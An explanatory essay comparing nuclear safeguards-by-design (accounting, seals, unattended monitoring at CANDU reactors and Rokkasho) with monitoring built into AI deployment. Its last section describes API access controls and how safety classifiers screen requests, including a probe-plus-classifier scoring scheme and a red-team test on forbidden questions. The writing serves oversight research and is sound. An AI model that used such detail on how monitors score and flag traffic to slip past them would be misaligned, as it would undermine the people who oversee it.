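# Safeguards-by-design in nuclear facilities and built-in monitoring in AI deployment

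## What do nuclear inspectors verify, and what are intrinsic and extrinsic barriers?

Safeguards-by-design is the practice of planning a nuclear facility, from the early drawings, so that international inspectors can later verify what happens inside it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sends the inspectors, promotes it to designers and governments as voluntary. "Safeguards" here means the measures the IAEA uses to check that states do not use civilian nuclear material or facilities to make weapons. It does not include reactor safety or site security.

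AI systems and hardware can also have built-in monitoring. A company can keep its model on its own servers and log every request, and an engineer can design a chip to report its location. Such features are called monitoring hooks here because they are designed to let someone observe or verify how people use a system. A hook might obstruct misuse by itself, or only when somebody is watching and able to act. Nuclear specialists faced this question before AI specialists did.

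### The bargain behind inspection

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, defines nuclear-weapon states as those that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Every other member promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in all its peaceful activities. In return, the treaty recognises a right to civilian nuclear energy, promises the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge, and commits all members to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Non-nuclear-weapon states also have a commercial reason to comply, because members may not export nuclear material, or equipment specially made for processing it, to them unless safeguards cover the material.

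In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field, at over 1,300 facilities and other locations. Of those states, 182 had the comprehensive safeguards agreement that the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires of non-nuclear-weapon states. India, Israel and Pakistan accept safeguards only on particular items, and the five nuclear-weapon states offer selected facilities for safeguards.

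Under a comprehensive agreement, inspectors look first for diversion, which the IAEA's (2022) glossary of safeguards terms defines as the removal of nuclear material from peaceful activities for weapons "or for purposes unknown". Because the definition includes unknown purposes, inspectors don't have to find a weapons workshop. They also look for undeclared production at declared sites. An operator might put uranium targets into a reactor that is under safeguards, irradiate them, and remove them with plutonium inside, while the accounts for the declared fuel still balance. Finally, inspectors look for material and activities that the state has hidden entirely. In the 1990s, after undeclared material was found at undeclared locations in some states with comprehensive agreements, the IAEA drew up an additional protocol that gives inspectors more information and access to more places. In 2024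 it was in force in 137 of the 182 states with such agreements.

The IAEA uses the significant quantity to judge how much missing material is cause for concern. This is the approximate amount from which it cannot rule out the making of a bomb. The significant quantity is 8 kg for plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 (the isotope that sustains a chain reaction) for highly enriched uranium, and 75 kg of uranium-235 for low-enriched uranium. These figures allow for losses in manufacture, so they differ from the critical masses in physics textbooks.

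### The inspectors' tools

Accounting for material comes before everything else. The operator divides a site into areas, measures what enters and leaves each one, and takes stock periodically. The sum is simple:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

At a reactor, inspectors can mostly count the fuel, because it comes in whole assemblies with identifying marks. In a plant that handles powder, liquid or gas, every weighing and sample has some error, so the amount that appears to be missing is rarely exactly zero. The IAEA therefore compares that amount with the measurement uncertainty, and generally sets the risk of a false alarm low, for example at 1%.

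Suppose the errors in a plant's plutonium balance are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 kg. With a 1% false-alarm rate, the alarm threshold is about 4.7 kg of missing plutonium, and inspectors would detect the removal of 8 kg about 95% of the time. If the standard deviation is 8 kg, the threshold rises to 18.6 kg, and inspectors would miss the same removal about 90% of the time. Plants that process more material tend to have larger errors, so they need other safeguards in addition to accounting.

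Inspectors use seals and cameras to avoid remeasuring a container at every visit. After measuring it, they close it with a seal that shows tampering or point a camera at it. This maintains what the IAEA calls continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record that nobody has moved or altered the material since the last check. Some seals are single-use devices with a unique marking, while others contain a battery and a circuit that logs each opening and protects the log cryptographically. Unattended monitoring systems use sensors to record nuclear material or its movement with no inspector present and, where the state agrees, send the data to the IAEA. A broken seal proves little on its own, since someone may have broken it by accident or in an emergency, so inspectors have to go back and verify the material.

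Inspectors on site compare records with reports, take their own measurements, check the instruments and service the seals. For routine inspections, the IAEA gives at least 24 hours' notice at plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and at least a week elsewhere, though it may carry out some without notice. Inspectors can also wipe surfaces with clean cotton cloths. Laboratories then examine single particles from the cloths, each a few thousandths of a millimetre across, for traces of undeclared nuclear work.

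Inspectors also check the building. A state must send the IAEA preliminary information about a new facility as soon as it decides to build, and more as the design takes shape. The IAEA uses this information to decide where to draw the accounting areas and where to measure. Its inspectors then compare the finished plant with the declared design, and they keep the right to return until they have confirmed that the plant is decommissioned. Sharing the design early allows designers to accommodate inspection before the plant is built.

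These tools raise the chance that a state will be caught taking material, but none of them physically stops it. The IAEA expects the fear of early discovery to deter states. The tools also work only where inspectors can get in. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, reported that Iran had not let inspectors into its bombed facilities since June 2025.

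### Barriers in the technology and barriers in institutions

Specialists use the wider term "proliferation resistance" for everything about a nuclear energy system that makes it harder for a state to use the system to acquire weapons. This resistance comes from intrinsic barriers, which result from the technical design, and extrinsic barriers, which result from decisions and institutions, such as treaties, inspections and laws.

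Low-enriched fuel is the standard example of an intrinsic barrier, and it appears in the US National Research Council's *Proliferation Risk in Nuclear Fuel Cycles* (2011), a summary of an expert workshop. Uranium is low-enriched when less than 20% of it is uranium-235, and most power reactors run on fuel of about 5% or less. Nobody can make a bomb from such fuel without enriching it further. The IAEA estimates that turning low-enriched uranium into finished weapon components takes three to twelve months, against seven to ten days for highly enriched uranium metal, assuming that all the necessary facilities already exist and work. The barrier remains if the government changes, withdraws from its treaties or expels the inspectors, but it is much weaker against a state that owns an enrichment plant.

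An inspection agreement is an equally clear example of an extrinsic barrier. It requires the state to give inspectors access to its records and facilities, so cheating risks exposure. The agreement doesn't change the uranium itself, and it lasts only as long as the state honours it.

Most specialists want both kinds of barrier. Zentner, in *Nuclear Proliferation*, cites the principle, from an IAEA project on new reactor designs, that neither intrinsic features nor extrinsic measures suffice alone. He also describes a study of a proposed South Korean fuel cycle, which found that adding barriers does not guarantee robustness, because robustness depends on how the whole system works together. No known design completely prevents proliferation. William Charlton, a nuclear engineer who spoke at the workshop, said that a state can eventually succeed and that the question is how long it needs. Zentner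 considers it more productive to ask how far a design lends itself to verification than to search for a technology that nobody can misuse.

Monitoring equipment built into a plant is hard to classify as intrinsic or extrinsic. A sensor in the wall of a fuel channel is part of the technical design and keeps recording regardless of political decisions. But it doesn't block anything, and its records matter only if someone has the right to read them and the power to respond. The National Research Council summary also lists difficulty of detection among the intrinsic barriers, then adds that it has extrinsic aspects. The definition that Zentner calls generally accepted, from a 2002 IAEA report, partly settles the question by counting as intrinsic any design feature that makes extrinsic measures easier to carry out. Under this definition, a mounting for an inspector's camera is intrinsic, but the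 status of the camera is less clear because it is also part of the safeguards, which count as extrinsic.

### The AI vocabulary

An AI model that writes text and computer code consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that calculates with them. During training, a computer processes enormous amounts of text and other data and repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model's outputs come close to the desired ones. Running the model means using the weights to compute an answer to a request, which takes far less computing than training. Anyone with the weights and suitable computers can run the model without repeating the training, and the weights of even a very large model fit on a few hard drives.

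Developers release models in two main ways. Many offer access through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send requests to the developer's servers and receive answers. When a model is available only through an API, its weights stay under the developer's control. The other way is to release an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download. The developer then has no technical means of seeing what people do with their copies.

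Training and running large models depend on AI chips, processors that perform huge numbers of multiplications in parallel. A data centre is a building that houses thousands of these chips, with the power supply, cooling and network cables they need. The largest training runs use tens of thousands of chips for weeks or months.

### Why people compare the two fields, and where the comparison strains

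Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Some compare arms races, others compare the safety regulation of power plants, and many take the IAEA as a model for an international AI body, an idea that OpenAI's leaders also put forward in 2023. The analogy is attractive because both technologies have civilian and military uses, both could do harm on a vast scale, and the nuclear field has decades of practice in checking the promises of states that distrust one another. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) discusses another attraction, the NPT's exchange of access for inspection, which some scholars would offer to countries that want advanced AI. It cautions that international agreements are hard to enforce when geopolitical tension is high.

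Baker, who studied nuclear arms control in 2023, makes the most hopeful argument about verification. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes his conclusion that, with certain preparations, the foreseeable difficulties would shrink to a level that arms control has already managed. Hatz explains that this conclusion depends on verifying things that inspectors can physically find, above all chips, and on developing the methods in advance. It therefore does not show that anyone could verify an AI treaty today. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) also draws on arms control, and notes that the IAEA checks declarations for completeness as well as correctness. Completeness is harder to verify in both fields. For example, inspectors who have counted every chip in a declared data centre still have to check for undeclared data centres.

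Critics reply that nuclear inspectors measure physical things. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that they can count centrifuges and measure isotopes, and argues that an "IAEA for AI" without some equivalent would copy the institution but not the source of its knowledge. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) similarly argues that trained experts can check a nuclear measurement against an objective standard, whereas no examination of a model's inner workings yet produces evidence that experts everywhere would accept. The works in Hatz's review add that AI changes faster than institutions do, that private companies dominate it, and that governments disagree about how dangerous it is.

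Hatz answers that a comparison can be useful even where the two cases differ, because we learn something by finding out that a nuclear method would fail for AI. This is a fair defence of studying the nuclear case, but it does not support applying any particular nuclear method to AI, and each method needs its own justification.

For safeguards, the main difference between plutonium and AI model weights is that weights can be copied. If someone takes 8 kg of plutonium from a store, a good enough measurement will detect the loss. Copying a file of weights leaves the original in place, so the next inventory will show nothing missing. Sastry and colleagues favour controls on AI hardware partly because chips, like nuclear material, are tangible. But Hatz reports that they concede the release of trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine controls centred on hardware. Chips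 are easier to account for than weights because a stolen chip is missing from its rack. However, they emit no radiation that would help inspectors find them, and a perfect count of one company's chips would not reveal who was running a copy of its model on chips owned by someone else.

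## How is a nuclear facility designed to be easier to inspect?

Inspectors can physically check plutonium only where they can reach it, see it or put an instrument beside it. In a reactor or a reprocessing plant they often can't, because the material is intensely radioactive and sits behind thick concrete. Engineers' design choices, made years before the first inspection, determine whether a camera has a clear view or a detector has a cable.

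The IAEA's 2014 guide, *International Safeguards in the Design of Nuclear Reactors*, applies safeguards-by-design to every phase of a facility's life, from the early drawings through decommissioning. The IAEA wants to avoid expensive retrofits and to make inspection more effective and less of a burden. It describes the practice as a dialogue rather than a set of specifications, and its guidance has no legal status. At the concept stage, the layout isn't fixed, so nobody can say exactly where a camera should go, but the designer can still learn that inspectors will want to watch the fuel pond and that their camera will need light.

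### From wall brackets to the route of the fuel

The simplest measures make room for equipment that the IAEA will bring later. *Basic Principles of Safeguards by Design* (Whitlock, 2025) lists wall brackets for cameras, penetrations (holes that carry cables through a wall), conduits to protect the cables, cabinets for the electronics and points where inspectors can attach seals. Whitlock, who works for the IAEA, describes these as minor, inexpensive changes while the design is on paper, but significant costs once the design is final or the plant is built. For example, drilling a new hole through a reactor's containment, the thick shell that holds in radioactive material after an accident, alters a structure that the safety regulator has already approved. The IAEA's *International Safeguards in the Design of Uranium Conversion Plants* (2017) therefore includes lower licensing risk among the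 aims of early planning.

Cameras and detectors also need uninterrupted power and a secure data line, and cameras need light at all hours. The IAEA thinks that reliable power and data lines throughout a plant would deal with some of the most costly parts of a retrofit. They would also make it easier to replace equipment as it becomes obsolete.

Much of the other advice concerns small mistakes. An overhead crane can block a camera, and an electrician can disable a detector by opening an unlabelled switch. In its 2019 guidance on reprocessing plants, the IAEA also asks designers to build the attachment points for seals into the structure, because someone may be able to remove a fitting that was welded on later without breaking the seal. Even accidents take up the operator's time, because inspectors have to follow up an obstructed camera or a damaged seal.

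Inspectors check spent fuel ponds for Cherenkov light, a faint glow that used fuel gives off under water. They look through a viewing device from directly above each assembly, so they need a bridge to stand on. The designer can help by storing the fuel in a single layer, keeping the water clear and its surface still, and choosing lamps whose light doesn't mask the glow. The cooling water should return to the pond by a route that causes no turbulence over the fuel.

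An unattended monitoring system takes more planning. Its sensors sit beside the fuel's route, while the supporting electronics usually sit outside the containment, where technicians can reach them. The system needs its own battery and data store, and it can send pictures, measurements and fault reports to the IAEA, so inspectors can learn of a failed instrument before they travel. Inspectors also have to be able to interpret the signals, so the IAEA advises designers to plan transport routes so that the instruments can distinguish a routine fuel transfer from other work, and fuel from other objects.

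The IAEA relies on a great deal of such equipment. In 2025, it maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

The most far-reaching measures change the plant or the material. Whitlock explains that designers can alter the layout, the containers, or the form and flow of the material to make diversion technically harder or seals easier to apply. A building with fewer openings large enough for a fuel assembly needs fewer cameras and seals, and gives the operator fewer ways to take fuel out unnoticed. A supplier of dry storage for spent fuel can design containers with a seal that shows whether anyone has opened or moved them.

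Whitlock also gives a hypothetical example from decommissioning. The operator of a fuel factory plans to demolish an old building and learns from the IAEA that the waste would contain enough uranium to stay under safeguards indefinitely. The operator changes the process to leave less uranium in the waste and arranges for the IAEA to measure the concentration. Inspectors can then stop monitoring the waste.

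A wall without a door makes it harder to remove nuclear material even when nobody is watching, while a camera bracket helps only once a camera is mounted on it. The state that owns the building can still cut a door into the wall, which is one reason inspectors keep the right to return.

### What the state must do and what the designer may do

Since 1992, states have had to send the IAEA preliminary design information as soon as they decide to build a nuclear facility. Previously, they had until 180 days before nuclear material entered the plant, as Mayhew explains in *Safeguards by Design and Advanced Reactors*, a 2024 paper from the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation. *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009) points out that by then, workers had finished the building and were probably well into testing it. Any equipment the IAEA asked for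 had to go into a completed plant.

Even the present rule takes effect late for a designer, because it binds the state where the plant will be built only once someone decides to build. By then, a company may have spent years designing the reactor, often in another country and without a buyer. Safeguards-by-design starts the discussion of safeguards during those years, but no treaty requires the company to take part.

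In the process the IAEA outlines, the designer and the national safeguards authority tell the IAEA about the project at the concept stage, and the IAEA may suggest how it would verify such a plant. During basic design, the IAEA sketches the accounting areas and measurement points, the designer checks that there is enough space and power for the instruments, and the parties can trace every path by which material might leave unobserved. Once the final design fixes the dimensions, they confirm that the chosen equipment will work and prepare the design information questionnaire, the form on which the state declares the plant's features.

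Inspectors may visit as soon as construction starts. They can photograph the moulds for the concrete before the builders fill them, and later walk through the building to look for anything the plans don't show. The IAEA prefers to have its equipment working before nuclear material arrives, and uses the first material to calibrate or test the equipment. When the plant closes, inspectors check that the operator has removed the material and has removed or disabled the essential equipment. They work from a list that the original designers can help write.

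The state has to declare the design, report changes and let inspectors verify its declarations. The concept-stage talks, the brackets and the tracing of escape paths are voluntary. The IAEA can't require them, though a government could make them a condition of a national licence.

Designers were practising safeguards-by-design before it had that name, as the two cases below show. The IAEA began to promote it under that name after a workshop in Vienna in autumn 2008. *Improving the Safeguardability of Nuclear Facilities* (Bjornard, Bari and colleagues, 2009) describes the workshop, whose participants asked for guidelines for each type of facility. The IAEA published a general guide in 2013 and six more guides by 2019, covering reactors, fuel fabrication, uranium conversion, spent fuel storage, reprocessing and enrichment. A preprint on radioactive waste followed in 2024.

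Bjornard and colleagues, who worked mainly at US national laboratories, also wrote out a full design process for American conditions. Of its 55 steps, 14 served IAEA requirements and 41 served domestic ones. The team wanted safeguards engineers to work closely with safety engineers, who already study which failures are likely and how often they occur, because such failures can cause false alarms. For example, a power failure or an accident can interrupt a camera's record and leave inspectors with an anomaly to investigate.

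### CANDU: counting fuel that nobody can approach

Operators shut down most power reactors every 12 to 18 months, open the vessel and replace some of the fuel. Inspectors can attend, count the fuel assemblies, and then put a seal on a slab or shield above the vessel. If the seal is intact at the next shutdown, nobody has opened the core in between.

This method doesn't work for CANDU, a Canadian heavy-water reactor. Its operators refuel routinely throughout the year while the reactor is running, so a seal could not stay on the core. The fuel consists of short bundles in horizontal channels. Remotely controlled machines connect to the ends of a channel, push fresh bundles in and take used ones out. Inspectors can't follow the fuel in person because it is inaccessible until it reaches the storage pond, or spent fuel bay. Without instruments, there would be a gap in the record between the core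 and the pond. A state might exploit it by removing used bundles on the way, or by putting undeclared uranium into a channel and retrieving it after irradiation.

The size of the bundles has mixed effects. The IAEA compares small fuel elements in general with CANDU's and observes that a state would have to divert more of them to obtain a useful quantity but could hide each one more easily.

From the late 1970s, engineers developed an unattended monitoring system for these reactors with support from Canadian researchers. Whitlock reports that the standard CANDU design came to include core-discharge monitors, which detect irradiated fuel as it leaves the core, and bundle counters, which count bundles on their way to the pond. Suppose the operator declares that eight bundles came out on Tuesday. The monitors should show a matching discharge, the counters should show eight bundles passing, and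 inspectors should later find eight more in the pond. If the counters show seven, inspectors know there is a discrepancy and when it arose. They still have to find out whether somebody took a bundle, a machine jammed or a detector failed.

This equipment gives the IAEA continuity of knowledge over a route that inspectors cannot walk. The case also shows why timing matters, since instruments that monitor a running reactor may have to work under seal inside the containment, with cables leading out of it. The case is good evidence that designers can build such monitoring into a standard product. It is weaker evidence of how much anyone gains from doing so, because Whitlock gives no figures for the system's cost, its counting errors or the inspection days it saves.

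### Rokkasho: when accounting is not enough

A reprocessing plant is harder to monitor than a reactor because it turns fuel assemblies, which inspectors can count, into liquid in tanks and pipes. Machines chop up the spent fuel, acid dissolves it, and chemical processes separate the plutonium and uranium from the waste.

The Rokkasho plant in northern Japan is designed to handle 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, measured by heavy metal content. When Japan decided to build it in the 1980s, the IAEA had no model for safeguards on that scale. *Designing and Operating for Safeguards* (Johnson and Ehinger, 2010) names two smaller plants as the only starting points: Karlsruhe in Germany, which handled about 30 tonnes a year, and Tokai in Japan, about 100.

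Karlsruhe produced around 300 kg of plutonium a year from 30 tonnes of spent fuel, or 1%. At the same proportion, 800 tonnes of spent fuel contain 8,000 kg of plutonium, or 1,000 significant quantities. If, for illustration, the year's measurements have an uncertainty of 1%, that amounts to 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. If 80 kg is the standard deviation of the plutonium balance, a 1% false-alarm rate puts the alarm threshold at 186 kg. The chance of an alarm after someone has taken 8 kg is then about 1.3%, compared with 1% when nothing is missing. In the earlier example, an uncertainty of 2 kg gave good odds of detection, but here 2 kg would be only 0.025% of the plutonium processed.

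Closing the accounts more often helps because less plutonium passes through the plant in each period. The following figures are based on a constant uncertainty of 1% of the plutonium processed and exclude the additional errors in measuring what remains in the tanks and pipes.

| Accounting period | Plutonium processed | Uncertainty (1%) | Alarm threshold | Chance of detecting 8 kg taken within the period |
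|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 8,000 kg | 80 kg | 186 kg | 1.3% |
| One month | 667 kg | 6.7 kg | 15.5 kg | 13% |
| Ten days | 222 kg | 2.2 kg | 5.2 kg | 90% |

The last row applies only to a sudden theft. A state that spread the 8 kg over the year would take about 0.2 kg in each ten-day period, far below the threshold. A badly calibrated tank could also produce the same error in every measurement, which frequent accounting would not average out. With 36 tests a year, each with a 1% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 30%.

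Rokkasho's safeguards include a check about every ten days. The IAEA adopted this interval partly because the plant's automatic sampling system can't draw from many tanks at once, so inspectors could not collect enough samples for a monthly check. Between checks, some plutonium always remains in pipes, pumps and evaporators where nobody can measure it directly. The operator built scale models of some of this equipment to learn how to estimate the amount.

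More than 50 experts from five countries, the European Commission and the IAEA studied the problem between 1988 and 1992 and recognised that the available measurements could not reliably detect, in time, the diversion of one significant quantity from a plant of this size. The IAEA therefore relied mainly on continuous monitoring of the process. According to Johnson and Ehinger, the plant has more than 50 measurement and monitoring systems and about 70 camera systems, which produce hundreds of signals.

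In their fuller report, Ehinger and Johnson describe what some of these instruments do. Twelve cameras monitor the storage ponds, and six underwater cameras confirm that transport casks leave empty. Eight neutron and eight gamma detectors in the unloading canals register each fuel assembly and its direction of travel. Their readings also distinguish fuel from other reactor parts, which emit gamma rays but no neutrons. Where machines cut up the fuel, four devices, each combining a camera and a radiation detector, monitor it through openings in the cell walls.

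Once the fuel has dissolved, inspectors track the solution. Just under 100 of the plant's hundreds of vessels matter for safeguards, and instruments in the main process tanks record the volume and density of their contents. If somebody drew off solution, the level in one tank would fall without the declared rise in another. The instruments would also record a transfer at an unexpected time. Monitoring can therefore detect a removal that accounting could show only as a wrong total and, at Rokkasho, might not show at all.

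The tank instruments don't measure how much plutonium the solution contains, however, so inspectors still need samples, which they analyse in their laboratory on the site. They also follow the flow of neptunium, another element in spent fuel, and compare it with the pattern the operator has declared, because a difference would suggest that the plant is running in an undeclared way.

Plutonium could also leave in the waste. Neutron counters there measure curium, which accompanies plutonium in spent fuel, and inspectors calculate the plutonium from the ratio between the two elements in the dissolved fuel. Ehinger and Johnson report continuing discussion about whether the same ratio holds for fuel that did not dissolve. Monitoring doesn't reduce the 80 kg, but it adds evidence that an honest operator can easily provide and a dishonest one would have to falsify in several places at once.

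Rokkasho also shows how early planning can fall short. The operator, Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited, supplied preliminary design information very early, but the IAEA did not yet know which safeguards it would require, and the operator's contracts made the design very hard to change. Both sides started their data systems late, and the operator then had to change the format of its declarations at considerable cost. The project team also had to retrofit data protection to most of the shared instruments.

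Careful preparation did not prevent a fault in the tank where the dissolved fuel is first measured precisely. Instruments there bubble air through submerged tubes and infer the amount of liquid from the pressure. The Japanese had built an exact copy of the tank at a demonstration facility, but during commissioning engineers discovered that sheaths fitted to steady the tubes were trapping the bubbles and distorting the readings. The operator cut the sheaths away at the IAEA's request, which took a great deal of time and money.

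Construction of the plant began in 1993 and was due to finish in 1997, but the plant was still unfinished in mid-2025. By then, its expected construction cost had reached 3.7 trillion yen, about $25 billion, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Rokkasho costs rise again* (2025). World Nuclear News' *Japanese reprocessing plant delayed by another year* connects the delays with the unit that turns liquid waste into glass and with new safety rules. The plant's total cost should not be treated as the cost of safeguards, nor should its long delays be blamed on them. Because the plant was unfinished, its safeguards had not been tested in full commercial operation when Ehinger and Johnson wrote of their "anticipated success."

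### How much does early design save?

The IAEA estimates that safeguards can cost as little as 0.1% of a nuclear power plant's capital cost, or $10 million for a $10 billion plant, if the designers plan for them early. This suggests that early planning is affordable, but the IAEA doesn't show how it arrived at the estimate. It also gives no corresponding percentage for a retrofit, so readers can't calculate how much early planning saves.

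The usual argument for large savings comes from systems engineering, the discipline of managing complex projects. Bjornard and colleagues say that conceptual design often accounts for about 8% of a project's lifetime cost but commits the project to 70 to 80% of it, because later work has to follow the early choices. The IAEA makes a similar point with a curve it labels hypothetical, in which a correction costs many times more after construction. This is a reasonable inference from large projects in general, but neither group measured the cost of adding a camera or a detector to comparable plants at different stages.

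Tokai provides more direct evidence about retrofits. Ehinger and Johnson report that the IAEA had little or no say in the plant's early design and that its first attempts to add safeguards were unusable or inadequate. In 1987 it started a 28-item improvement plan that took about ten years. The IAEA and the operator concluded that an unattended sampling system would be too intrusive and expensive to add, and Ehinger and Johnson call laying data lines in an existing plant "nearly impossible". The failures are specific and the engineers describing them are well informed, but the evidence is testimony and includes no cost figures.

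Mayhew quotes former IAEA officials who similarly recalled that fitting unattended monitoring systems into existing plants was "costly, time consuming" and disruptive for operators, and that the compromises made safeguards less effective. The officials had first-hand experience, but they may remember the worst retrofits most clearly.

There is also little evidence on inspection effort. Continuous inspection at Tokai took one inspector on each of three daily shifts, with more for the monthly checks, so there was work to save. In the 1980s the IAEA decided that unattended systems were worth installing where savings from reduced inspection would recover their cost within three years. This was a rule for choosing sites, and Mayhew reports no figures on whether the installed systems met it.

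Some of the equipment at Rokkasho created extra work. Johnson and Ehinger complain that inspectors spend a great deal of time reviewing camera recordings, even with better software, and that unattended systems can defeat their purpose if they need a lot of maintenance. They would have preferred fewer cameras and more inventive automatic instruments. The plant's location in a remote part of Japan favoured unattended equipment, while a plant within easy reach of Vienna might rely more on visits.

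Westinghouse, an American reactor company, concluded in 2023 that considering safeguards from the start was a net benefit for its eVinci microreactor. Mayhew explains that the company weighed extra design work, costs and possible delays against the chance to sell in countries that require IAEA safeguards. Westinghouse was assessing its own product, so the result shows that one vendor saw a business case but does not establish that others would.

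Running a cable through a planned opening is very likely cheaper than drilling one later, but how much it saves is unknown, as is its effect on the chance of detecting diversion. Early engagement also costs money. Whitlock acknowledges that custom equipment can require significant resources from the state. Some of that money will go into designs that are never built.

### Why many new reactor designs leave safeguards late

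Designing for inspection has become more urgent with small modular reactors, which companies hope to make in factories and ship to customers. If a manufacturer leaves no room for a detector in a standard model, every customer who buys that model will have the same problem. Hunt (2026), in *IAEA's projections suggest there could be 1,000 SMRs by 2060*, reports that in the IAEA's high scenario these reactors could supply up to 284 gigawatts by 2060, which would take 946 units of 300 megawatts each.

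Some new designs also make the inspectors' usual methods harder or impossible to use. Several use molten metal as a coolant instead of water, so inspectors cannot see through it to count the fuel. Small fuel elements may be stacked in layers that hide the ones below. A core that stays sealed for years makes diversion much harder, but it also prevents the annual inventory on which the IAEA normally relies. Such a core may also start with more fissile material than it needs, along with materials that absorb the surplus neutrons. Undeclared uranium targets would absorb neutrons too, and the IAEA warns that the effect could look much the same from outside. It suggests that designers could be required to show that nobody can insert a target.

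In 2022, more than 80 small modular reactor designs were at some stage of development or deployment in 18 countries. According to Mayhew, most developers of advanced reactors in 2024 were either unaware of safeguards requirements or not considering them. They put safety first, then security against theft and sabotage, then safeguards. That order makes commercial sense, since a company can't sell a reactor without a safety licence, and Mayhew found no record of a state requiring safeguards-by-design for that licence.

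Mayhew calls the situation a catch-22. The IAEA expects governments and industry to implement safeguards-by-design. Governments expect industry to do it and refer companies to the IAEA. Companies, if they think about safeguards at all, wait for the IAEA to tell them what to do. The IAEA lacks the staff and money to approach every developer, and if it approached only a few, it could appear to favour them over their competitors. The national programmes that support its safeguards work sometimes hesitate for the same reason.

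The companies that do approach the IAEA often hope for an approval that would help them sell their reactor, but the IAEA can't give one. It has to stay neutral between vendors, and a general approval would be hard to reconcile with how safeguards work. The IAEA adapts its measures to each state's nuclear activities and capabilities, so the same reactor may need different measures in two countries, and the IAEA says no single specification exists. It can discuss how it might verify a design, but it can't promise that the design will be acceptable wherever a customer builds it.

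Without a requirement, engineers may also lack the authority to design for safeguards. Bjornard and colleagues noted in 2009 that project management systems don't let designers work on features that nobody has specified, and they expected formal requirements to become necessary. Mayhew compares this with the US Department of Energy, which revised its approach to designing for safety between 2005 and 2008. That effort succeeded with strong backing from senior management, but there was no comparable pressure to design for safeguards.

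Exporting reactors creates another gap, because many developers work in nuclear-weapon states, which are not required to let the IAEA check their fuel. If a factory in such a state seals the fuel inside a reactor and ships it to a country where safeguards apply, inspectors may receive a closed unit whose contents they have never verified. It is also unclear who should supply the early design information, because the importing state is responsible for providing it but the foreign manufacturer has the knowledge. Mayhew suggests that governments could make safeguards-by-design a condition of reactor licences, and that prospective buyers could ask for it. Buyers may have more immediate influence, since they will have to accommodate the inspections.

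The IAEA has meanwhile opened several channels for discussing safeguards-by-design. *Safeguards by Design* (Whitlock, 2022) describes exchanges of design information through the national support programmes and discussions with regulators in a forum on small modular reactors. *IAEA's non-proliferation safeguards and industry's role* (Madden, July 2026) announced that safeguards-by-design would be a central focus of the IAEA's next safeguards symposium, with a training day for engineers, designers and project managers. Madden, who evaluates safeguards for the IAEA, still described the practice as guidance.

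The symposium opened in Vienna on 9 November 2026, with around 1,000 participants from more than 100 countries. Massimo Aparo, head of the IAEA's safeguards department, said achievements since the previous symposium in 2022 included closer collaboration with industry and regulators on designing nuclear technology. Xinhua's report of the opening mentions no new requirements for designers and gives no count of reactors whose design changed as a result of this collaboration.

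## What can a developer prevent by offering a model only through an API?

The instruments at Rokkasho can record a removal of plutonium but can't stop it, and adding new ones to a finished plant is slow and expensive. A company that offers an AI model only through an API can refuse a request, because every request goes through servers the company controls. It can also add or replace controls long after customers have started using the model.

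### One request, from account to answer

A programmer who wants a model to look for security flaws in her employer's software first needs an account. The provider may ask only for an email address and a payment card, or it may check an identity document and ask where she works. It can turn away applicants from countries it doesn't serve and reserve some models for organisations it has vetted.

A customer's software sends each request with a key that identifies the account. The provider's servers can check the key, estimate the request's country of origin from its network address, and count the account's requests to enforce a quota. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) lists quotas both as a limit on use and as a defence against customers who would train a copy of the model on its answers. A quota does little against someone who needs only one dangerous answer, so the provider also has to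 examine the request itself.

Providers can screen each request with a filter, often a classifier, which is a smaller AI model trained to sort text into categories such as harmless and dangerous. If the request passes, the main model may still decline to answer because of its training. A classifier can also score the answer as the model writes it and stop it partway through. The provider can also send a blocked request to a weaker model. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, did this with Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company tells users when a request is blocked and has an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer instead.

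After the model answers a request, the provider can keep a record for later review and suspend the account. Suspension prevents further requests, but the customer keeps any answers already received.

An attacker who had stolen a company's software might send exactly the same request as a programmer who works there. A classifier uses only the text, so it can't tell them apart. An identity check might, if it establishes that the programmer works for the company, but it can't predict what she will ask next week. Providers therefore use both classifiers and identity checks.

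### What the filters catch and what they cost

Anthropic has published detailed results for its filters against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), had one classifier for requests and another for answers. It refused an extra 0.38% of 5,000 sampled conversations and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

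Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, redesigned the system so that a classifier judges each part of an answer together with the request that led to it. This made screening more expensive, so they split it into two stages. The first stage is a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that the main model computes anyway while writing. It costs almost nothing to run. The probe's score is a running average, which keeps a single odd word from stopping a harmless answer. If the score passes a threshold, a separate classifier examines the exchange too, and the system combines the results:

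final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The team tried this for a month on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of requests.

The team recruited testers to find weaknesses by seeking detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. It recorded a "high-risk vulnerability" whenever one method worked on more than five of the questions, with answers that scored at least half as well as an unprotected model's.

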